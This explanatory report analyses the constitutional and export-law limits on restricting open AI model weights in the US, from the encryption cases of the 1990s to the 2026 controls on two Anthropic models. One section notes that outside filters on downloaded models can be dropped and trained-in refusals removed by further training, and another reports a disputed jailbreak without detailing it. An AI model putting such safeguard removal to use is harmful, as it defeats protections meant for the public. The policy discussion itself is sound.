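# Constitutional limits on restricting the publication of open AI model weights in the United States

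## What are open model weights, and how do US courts review limits on speech?

Open model weights are the numbers an artificial intelligence model learns in training, posted online so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Meta, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek all publish some of their models this way. A US government limit on publishing weights would raise questions under the First Amendment to the Constitution, which protects speech and the exercise of religion, and possibly under statutes that further protect religious practice. How a court would answer these questions is unsettled. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls it unclear whether weights are speech at all. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room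 to regulate open-weight models.

The question became practical in 2026. In July, large US technology companies warned policymakers in an open letter that early limits would weaken competition and push users towards Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). OpenAI and Google signed some days later, but Anthropic did not, according to *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), which is hostile to Anthropic's position. By October, a federal licensing system existed in practice, although the administration had not published its terms, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

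### The numbers and the programs around them

A language model's weights are numbers it uses as multipliers. The model takes numbers that represent the text so far, multiplies them by weights and adds up the products. It repeats this arithmetic through a series of layers until it has a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. A program called the training code sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. It runs the model on a huge number of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer then has a file of numbers. A second program, the inference code, loads the file and applies it to what a user types to produce the output.

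The file can be very large. According to Metavert's *Open-Weight Models*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to process each fragment of text.

Source code, the form of a program that people write and read, looks very different from weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) printed the source code of a toy model next to its weights. He pointed out that anyone who knows a little Python (a common programming language) can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it by computer. In that respect, weights resemble object code, the binary instructions into which a computer translates a program before running it. The comparison matters because the older cases about software depend partly on who can read each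 form of a program.

A developer can open or close each of these parts separately. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* gives the example of a model whose inference code is public and whose weights are not. The reverse is more common among well-known releases. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but kept the training data and training code private, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out in *Untangling AI Openness*. Llama's licence also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The paper calls "open source" the wrong name for such a model. The accurate term is "open-weight", which also covers DeepSeek's R1, whose licence allows nearly any use.

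### Publishing a model and selling access to it

Most people use AI through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on the AI company's servers, so the company can screen inputs and outputs, keep records, close abusers' accounts, fix faults quickly or withdraw the model.

Publication ends most of that control. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, studied the effects of publication in a report for the White House. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found that users can retrain a downloaded model for purposes its developer never intended and run it on their own machines, where the developer does not see what they do. Hospitals and banks value running models locally because their data never leaves the building,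 but it also means that nobody is watching for misuse.

The developer also cannot take the model back. A website can delete the file, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that NTIA describes as designed to prevent control by any single party. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that open-weight releases are irreversible. However, the biggest models usually need rented data centres, so a legal order to a data-centre company can limit their use more effectively than the use of a model that fits on a laptop.

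The developer's safeguards are also weaker in a downloaded copy. Some, such as content filters, are separate programs that run alongside the model, and a person who runs the model alone can leave them out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling such outside safeguards trivial. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and further training can remove them. Users also find wordings that get past the refusals of closed models, but the company can respond when that happens.

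Openness also has benefits. Academic researchers can study models they could never afford to train, and control over the technology is less concentrated in a few firms. According to the same Singapore document, the best downloadable models are only several months behind the best closed ones.

### Four kinds of restriction

Lawmakers could limit open weights in several ways, and the constitutional arguments change with the design.

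A *licence before publication* requires the developer to apply to an agency and wait for permission before publishing. Publishing without permission breaks the rule even if the model turns out to be harmless. Export controls, which require a government licence to send certain technology abroad, can work this way because a file posted on the open internet is immediately available abroad.

A *threshold ban* forbids the release of any model above a set line. The line can be an amount of compute, meaning the calculation used in training, or a capability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. Compute is easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of danger. Model size has a similar problem. NTIA's instructions covered only models with at least tens of billions of weights, but NTIA conceded that newer, smaller models could match older, larger ones. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws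 Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends a hypothetical capability rule on the ground that it would restrict weights for what they enable people to do, regardless of what they might express.

A *ban on use or hosting* forbids people in the United States to run certain models or companies to offer them. It does not restrict the developer, who may be in Hangzhou and beyond the reach of US law. In July 2026, Masnick reported talk of such a ban on Chinese models and likened it to the campaign against TikTok. American users and cloud companies are the ones who stand to lose from this kind of ban.

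Under *liability after release*, anyone may publish, but a developer whose model causes harm may have to pay damages or a penalty. This can be severe in practice if the law imposes duties that no publisher of weights could perform, even though it looks like the mildest of the four. Nobel and colleagues make this point about S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required safety certifications and imposed continuing duties after release, but a developer cannot monitor or patch copies on other people's computers.

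### The constitutional text and the three levels of review

The First Amendment says that Congress "shall make no law ... abridging the freedom of speech ...". Although the text names only Congress, it binds every branch of federal, state and local government (Cohen, *Freedom of Speech and Press*, 2006). It does not bind private companies, so a website that removes a model on its own initiative violates nobody's First Amendment rights. An official who coerces the website into removing the model may well violate those rights. The Supreme Court applied that principle to pressure on insurers and banks in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024).

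Despite the words "no law," courts have always allowed some limits on speech. They ask how good the government's reason is and how closely the rule fits it, and they are stricter with some kinds of rules than others. How strict they are depends largely on whether the rule is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A limit on the volume of concerts in a park is content-neutral, but a volume limit that applied only to protest songs would be content-based.

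| Level of review | Where courts usually apply it | What the test requires | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Rules on conduct that expresses nothing | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | The challenger, who must rule out every conceivable justification |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral rules, conduct that mixes speech with something else, and advertising | An important aim, and a rule not substantially broader than necessary | The government |
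| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules | A compelling aim, and the least restrictive means of reaching it | The government |

Suppose Congress banned the publication of certain weights, and a court found that compulsory safety testing would protect the public just as well. Under strict scrutiny, the court would strike down the ban because a less restrictive measure would be as effective. Under intermediate scrutiny, the ban might survive, because the government need not choose the least restrictive option as long as the ban does not burden substantially more speech than its aim requires. Under rational basis review, the availability of a less restrictive alternative would hardly matter.

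The burden of proof matters because many claims about AI risk are forecasts. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for legislators, notes that under both heightened tests the government must show a harm that is "real" and "not merely conjectural", and that a preventive rule must contribute materially to solving the problem. National security can count as a compelling aim. Governments more often lose because the rule doesn't fit the aim closely enough, and they rarely win under strict scrutiny. In July 2024, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions on open weights were warranted. A challenger at that time could have quoted this conclusion against the government, but it is much weaker evidence now because newer models have far surpassed the ones it covered.

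Under the Supreme Court's current reading of the Free Exercise Clause, a law that treats religious and comparable secular conduct alike usually needs only a rational basis. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 (RFRA) sets a stricter test for federal rules. If a claimant shows that a federal rule substantially burdens a religious practice, the government must prove that the rule is the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling interest, even if the rule applies to everyone.

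### Striking down a law or exempting one claimant

A person can challenge a restriction on its face or as applied. In a facial challenge, the claimant argues that the law itself is invalid, and a win stops the government from enforcing the invalid part against anyone. In an as-applied challenge, the claimant argues only that the government may not use the law against their particular activity, and the ruling normally covers only the parties. A believer who sues under RFRA usually also seeks a narrow result, an exemption from a rule that otherwise stays in force.

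Judges much prefer narrow, as-applied challenges to facial ones. Outside speech cases, a facial challenger ordinarily has to show that the law is invalid in all its applications or has no plainly legitimate reach. Speech cases allow a somewhat easier but still difficult route called overbreadth, under which a court strikes down a law if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate reach. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), trade associations challenged two state laws on social media, and the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had looked mainly at the best-known applications. A court must first work out everything the law covers, then decide which of those applications are unconstitutional, and only then compare them with the lawful ones. For a statute on model weights, the court could have to consider chatbots, image generators and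 tools for designing proteins, as well as different publishers and ways of releasing a file. If a facial challenge fails, another developer can still bring an as-applied one.

This distinction is somewhat harder to apply to model weights. If a court exempts one demonstrator from a parade rule, everyone else still needs a permit, but if it exempts one developer from a ban on publishing a model, anyone in the world can download that model the same day. The government would then gain little from winning on appeal a year later, which gives judges a reason to be cautious about temporary relief. The developer can respond that delay also does damage, because models age in months and a right to publish next year may be worth very little.

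### The order of questions

The Congressional Research Service describes the usual sequence of steps in speech cases but warns that their number and order vary. A court asks whether the law regulates speech or conduct, whether the speech falls into an unprotected category such as fraud, and whether the rule is content-based. For a restriction on open weights, the sequence is roughly as follows, with the religious claims added.

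1. Is publishing weights speech that the First Amendment protects?
2. Whose rights does the restriction affect: only the publisher's, or also those of people who want to obtain and run the model?
3. Which level of review applies, and does the rule block publication in advance, as a licence requirement does?
4. Can the government prove that the danger is serious enough and that the rule fits it closely enough?
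5. If the rule survives all this, can a religious claimant still win an exemption?

A "no" to question 1 would not necessarily end the case. Rozenshtein, who thinks the answer is generally no, accepts that a limit on weights might still violate the rights of users. He compares weights to video games, whose sale the government could not ban even though, in his view, the object code on the disc is not itself protected speech.

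## Which US rules have reached model weights so far?

As of December 2026, no federal or state law forbids anyone from publishing model weights. The federal government nominally controlled some unpublished weights for four months in 2025, and in June 2026 it used export law to cut off access to two closed models. California's legislature passed a bill that could have blocked some releases, but the governor vetoed it.

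### Early caution in Washington and a veto in California

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies training very large models to report who held the weights and how they were protected from theft. It also directed NTIA to study the effects of publishing weights. The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In its July 2024 report, which was not binding, NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and be ready to act if a model crossed them, possibly by restricting access to weights. NTIA wanted officials to look at marginal risk, meaning the added danger of an open release compared with what people can already do with closed models or a search engine.

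California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and keep the ability to shut the model down. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model, including by publishing its weights, if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

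After open-weight developers objected, legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and made anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model responsible for the result. But the original developer still had to assess, before release, what other people might do with the model after modifying it for less than that.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He did not rely on the First Amendment, so the veto is weak evidence of whether the bill was constitutional. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It applies to open and closed models but does not forbid any release.

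### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first federal control on model weights themselves. BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the list of controlled items. The "E" marks the entry as technology rather than software.

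The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for trusted allies. The entry did not cover published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this left most open-source development outside the controls. The entry also left out closed models less powerful than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

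BIS said it made the exclusion because the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence outweighed the risks at that time. It did not concede that it lacked the power to control open weights or that the Constitution prevented it from doing so.

The rule restricted how a company could send its weights to a single customer, but the company could avoid licensing entirely by publishing them to everyone, including the governments that the rule aimed to keep them from. If the government ever defends a similar rule in court, a challenger could cite this gap to argue that the rule does not serve its stated purpose.

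Developers never had to comply, because in May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes what followed as a policy of non-enforcement. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further in favour of openness by leaving the choice between an open and a closed release essentially to the developer.

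### How far the "published" exclusion protects open weights

The Diffusion Rule's exemption drew on a much older provision, section 734.7 of the export regulations. The regulations do not cover unclassified technology and software once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, such as by posting them on a website open to everyone. This exclusion applies whoever downloads the file, so a developer whose weights are already on a public site needs no export licence when somebody in Beijing copies them.

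This is the strongest protection that open weights currently have in export law, and a developer can rely on it without proving that weights are speech. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* still connects it to the First Amendment, describing it as codifying the value of free access to information.

The exclusion for published material has limits, though. For example, a model that a developer plans to release tomorrow is not yet published, so the Commerce Department could try to impose a licence requirement before the release. The developer would answer that posting the file is what takes it outside the regulations. Exporters have generally understood the exclusion that way, but no court has tested the point for weights.

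The terms of release may also matter. DeepSeek's R1 easily fits the exclusion because its licence is very permissive. Llama's licence is a harder case because it puts conditions on redistribution and on use by the largest companies. Meta could argue that anyone can still get the file and pass it on, which is probably the better reading, but the government would have some basis for arguing otherwise.

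The more serious weakness is that the exclusion is a regulation, which BIS can amend. BIS already controls certain encryption software even after publication, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. It could add a similar exception for weights above some capability threshold.

The sanctions laws give firmer protection than the export regulations. The Berman Amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which underlies most US sanctions, bars the president from using the Act to control "informational materials". The export regulations have no such limit, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. If BIS removed weights from the published exclusion, developers would have to rely much more heavily on the Constitution.

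### The June 2026 letter on two closed models

The government next used export law against AI models without issuing a public rule. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter about its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Both models were closed, so customers never received the weights.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times (2026). The requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

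The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government seemed to be worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find too. But David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

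Lutnick relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

Neither provision fits the letter perfectly. The military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Four House members, two from each party, questioned the use of the other provision in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on June 18. The House members' letter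 asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice process that they believe the statute requires before a model is treated as an emerging technology. It also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

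The biggest legal difficulty was whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The regulations treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but Fable users see only the model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry had relied on. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. The Act would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

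The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability this way, giving it access begins to look like transferring the technology. The essay responds by comparing model access to sharing object code. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The essay's argument seems stronger under the existing text, although distillation may be a good reason for Congress to change it.

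The government has an easier statutory argument for controlling the weights themselves. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A letter that stopped a company from giving unpublished weights to a foreign laboratory would therefore avoid many of the Fable letter's problems. Stopping the company from publishing the weights would raise problems under the published exclusion and the First Amendment, including whether the letter is a prior restraint.

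### The Legion lawsuit and the withdrawal of the letter

After Anthropic complied with the letter, its customer Legion LegalTech sued the United States on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers. It depended on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company calling its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

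Legion asked the court to set the letter aside and to suspend it during the case. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. It also argued that Fable and its outputs were informational materials under the Berman Amendment, which was a statutory argument close to a free-speech one.

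The procedural claim faced an obstacle because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside the statute, though the latter is difficult to prove. Constitutional claims may therefore matter more in an export-control case than in a challenge to an ordinary regulation.

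The controls ended before the court had to decide any of this. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On June 30 the department ended the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal. But Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), describes the controls on both models as lifted, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the order as revoked.

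Legion then dropped its suit, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer warns there that other companies building on American AI face the same risk of sudden disruption. The dismissal left the government's reading of the law unresolved, and the government could still send another letter. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Under that process, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

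### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In July the debate turned to open weights. According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. The open letter from Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others was part of the industry's campaign against these ideas. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that the campaign went too far, because open models can cause foreseeable harm and their developers, like other developers, should have to reduce it.

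Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, said it opposed a ban on open-weight models. In its June statement on Fable, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a fair and open procedure based on technical evidence. It did not explain there how such a procedure would apply to the publication of weights. This is a large gap because a power to block deployments could amount to a licence requirement for open releases.

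Opponents of restrictions also make a strategic argument. An August article in Just Security contends that shutting down American open-weight development would push governments, universities and start-ups that cannot afford proprietary systems towards Chinese models. This is plausible as long as good Chinese models remain available for free, but it is a policy argument. A court would not strike down a rule merely because it helped a competitor, though it might ask whether the rule achieved anything if equivalent models stayed online.

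One proposal was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled items without a licence. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that BIS had not done so and that there was no blanket ban. Washington was relying on narrower measures, including limits on government purchases. An Entity List designation would have been an indirect way to stop Americans using a Chinese model, because it restricts what Americans send to the listed company, and a person who downloads DeepSeek's weights is receiving rather than sending.

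In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have banned imports of AI technology from China. Critics warned that it could make downloading DeepSeek's model a crime. The bill did not become law. A ban on foreign models would also raise a different legal question from a ban on publication by an American developer.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one of the few physical inputs that a government can intercept.

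BIS's next major rule targeted remote access to advanced chips and servers. It was issued as an interim final rule in November 2026 and took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a licence requirement now applies to advanced computing equipment in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. BIS attached the requirement to the hardware, over which its authority is much better established, so it did not have to treat each remote session as an export. The rule may make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train new models, but it does not forbid anyone to publish or download weights.

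No US court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech or whether the government may restrict their publication. The government's actions make such a ruling less likely. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule before developers had to comply, and the Commerce Department withdrew the Fable letter within three weeks. If a company delays an open release after a private conversation with officials, there may be no written order to challenge, and the company may prefer good relations with its regulator to years of litigation.

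## What did the encryption cases of the 1990s decide?

Three lawsuits over encryption software are the nearest thing to precedent for a dispute about publishing model weights. In each, someone wanted to publish code and the federal government demanded an export licence first. Most of the judges who decided whether source code is speech said it is, but none gave a binding answer about object code. Only one of the appeals court opinions is still in force, and it did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional.

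### Why a book could leave the country and a disk could not

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had long kept the best methods to themselves, partly so they could go on reading other countries' messages. In the first case, *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) told the court that the spread of encryption products would help foreign targets hide information vital to national security.

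Until late 1996, the State Department kept most encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and body armour, so exporting it required a licence. President Clinton then transferred control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. His order stated that the government controlled the software because of what it could do, not because of any information it conveyed. Government lawyers relied on that distinction throughout the litigation.

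Commerce treated encryption software more strictly than other software. It denied encryption software the exclusion that open-weight developers now rely on, which covers published software. It also counted posting encryption software online as an export unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Fletcher listed other exceptions that encryption software lost, including those for fundamental research and for programs already available from foreign sources.

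Under the Commerce rules, anyone could send abroad a book that contained encryption source code, but sending the same code on a disk required a licence. The State Department had already made a similar distinction. A foreign reader could type the printed code into a computer or scan the pages, and Commerce kept the right to control printed code that was easy to scan.

### Karn v. Department of State: a win for the government

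In February 1994, Philip Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contains printed source code for several encryption methods. The department answered within three weeks that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a disk with the same source code on it, and the department classified the disk as a "defense article". He appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

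Richey, a federal trial judge in Washington, DC, ruled for the government in March 1996. He first dismissed Karn's claim that the classification was arbitrary, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the president puts on the Munitions List. Both sides agreed that this bar did not apply to constitutional claims.

Richey did not decide in Karn whether the First Amendment protects code, though the case is sometimes remembered as a ruling against protection. He assumed for the sake of argument that the amendment covered source code together with its comments, which are notes for programmers that the computer ignores. He expressly declined to rule on source code without comments, though he remarked in a footnote that such code only serves to make a computer do something.

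The outcome depended on which test the court applied. Karn argued that his disk was pure speech and that strict scrutiny should apply. Richey reasoned that the government's reason for a rule matters more than the form of what it regulates. The government wanted to protect its ability to intercept messages and had no interest in the ideas the code expressed, so he found the rule content-neutral. He therefore used the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, a rule must be within the government's power, further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

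Karn's best argument was that the rule achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the same algorithms from the book and the internet, and the NSA could break some of them anyway. Richey refused to consider this. In his view, the president had decided that the spread of encryption would harm the country, and a court should not review that foreign policy judgment. He also found the rule narrow enough, since Karn had not identified any barrier to spreading the same information by other means.

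This is the most useful part of the opinion for a government that wants to restrict weights. A developer would probably argue that equivalent models are already online, and a judge who followed Richey would not examine the evidence. But it is hard to see how intermediate scrutiny can restrain the government much if courts cannot question its claim of danger.

Karn also argued that treating the book and the disk differently was irrational and therefore violated the Fifth Amendment. The government needed only a reasonable justification to defeat that claim, and Karn had conceded that encrypting something from the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk. He appealed, but the rules changed while the appeal was pending, and the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court in 1997.

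### Bernstein and the Snuffle program

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code fills fewer than four printed pages. The State Department controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short string of fixed length that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this was absurd, because anyone could build an encryption system out of a hash function. He wrote Snuffle to show how, so the program was partly a political argument. He left out the hash function, so Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone added one and compiled the source code into object code.

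In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish the source code for Snuffle and an academic paper about it. According to Judge Patel's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), the department ruled in August that Snuffle was a munition. Bernstein could not tell whether this included the paper, so in July 1993 he asked separately about the paper, two source files and two sets of instructions in English. The department answered that all five were munitions. It did not withdraw that answer for the paper until June 1995, four months after he sued.

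Bernstein won three rulings from Patel. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss his case and held that source code is speech. *Federal Court Denies Government's Motion to Dismiss Bernstein Case* (1996), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes this as the first such First Amendment ruling by a US court. The government had argued that the code's only purpose was to instruct a machine. According to Internet Library's digest of the ruling, Patel answered that the paper roll in a player piano also does nothing except make the piano play, yet the music recorded on it is still speech.

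In December 1996 Patel held that requiring a licence for encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication. But Clinton had just moved the controls to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to amend his complaint to challenge the new rules. He won again in August 1997.

In that third ruling, for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997), Patel criticized the rules for exempting code in print but not on disk. The government's lawyers had told her that turning printed code into a working program took considerable skill, and conceded that, with print exempt, the rules would hinder only less capable foreigners. Patel replied that the people most dangerous to national security were also the most likely to make the effort. Richey had treated other ways of publishing the code as a sign that the restriction was narrow,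 but Patel treated the print exception as evidence that the restriction did not serve its purpose. Her criticism seems logically right, although a government may reasonably want to slow down careless or hurried adversaries as well as determined ones.

Patel also rejected Bernstein's argument that encryption software fell under the Berman Amendment's exemption for informational materials. She held that the exemption did not cover items that the government controlled under the main export statute of the time. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has since replaced that statute, so her reading may not apply to a case about AI. Anthropic's customer Legion later made an argument similar to Bernstein's.

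Patel found the Commerce rules invalid on their face, but she barred the government only from enforcing them against Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. She suspended this order while the government appealed. She also wrote that her finding that source code is speech did not "remove encryption technology from all government regulation".

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in 1999

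A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one in May 1999. Writing for the majority, Fletcher asked whether officials had enough discretion to censor, and whether what they were licensing was closely enough connected to expression.

Fletcher found that the export rules clearly gave officials wide discretion. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security and foreign policy interests, with no more specific guidance. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but no deadline applied after a referral. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department but could not go to court. She thought such a system would tempt scientists to censor themselves even if officials never abused their power.

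The connection to expression was harder to establish, and Bernstein's evidence was decisive. Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, described in a statement an ancient method for finding a square root. You guess, divide the number by your guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat until the answer is close enough. Abelson also wrote the procedure as a short program. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code to state ideas exactly, as mathematicians use equations, and the government offered nothing to rebut this.

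The government argued that source code still differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered that source code cannot run a computer until a compiler translates it, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. More importantly, she rejected the argument that "one drop" of function could remove the protection expression otherwise has. She noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that nobody would say this gave the government power to license speech.

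Her two answers have different consequences for material that people cannot read. The first depends on the difference between source and object code and would not help a publisher of object code. The second could help, but only after the publisher had shown that the material expresses something.

Fletcher stressed that her decision was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and wrote that much of it "surely is not". She left open whether the rules were content-based. She noted that the government had not tried to show that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, so she did not have to decide how such a showing would affect the case.

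Judge Nelson dissented. He agreed that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas, but thought that exporting it was usually more like handing someone a tool, because most people who want encryption code want to keep their messages secret and could not read the code. He would have rejected the facial challenge and let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work. Judge Bright gave Fletcher the second vote needed for a majority, but he saw merit in Nelson's view of the code as a tool and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

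In a footnote, Fletcher expressed "no opinion" on whether object code is expressive enough for the same protection as source code, because Snuffle did not involve any object code and neither side had put in evidence about it. Yet the panel upheld a declaration by Patel that covered encryption software generally, including object code, because the regulations used shared definitions for everything and Fletcher thought a court had no power to rewrite them line by line. She assumed that Commerce would have kept controlling object code if it had known that it could not license source code. The relief was broad because of how the department had drafted its rules, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a ruling that object code is speech.

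### How Bernstein's case ended

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges. Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, granted it on September 30 and withdrew the panel's opinion. A withdrawn opinion is not precedent, so no judge has to follow it, though lawyers can still point to its reasoning.

The rehearing never took place, because the Commerce Department changed the rules again in January 2000. The new rules let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. A timeline on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, calls this "a big exception". The department still required a licence for most other encryption software in electronic form. In April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel.

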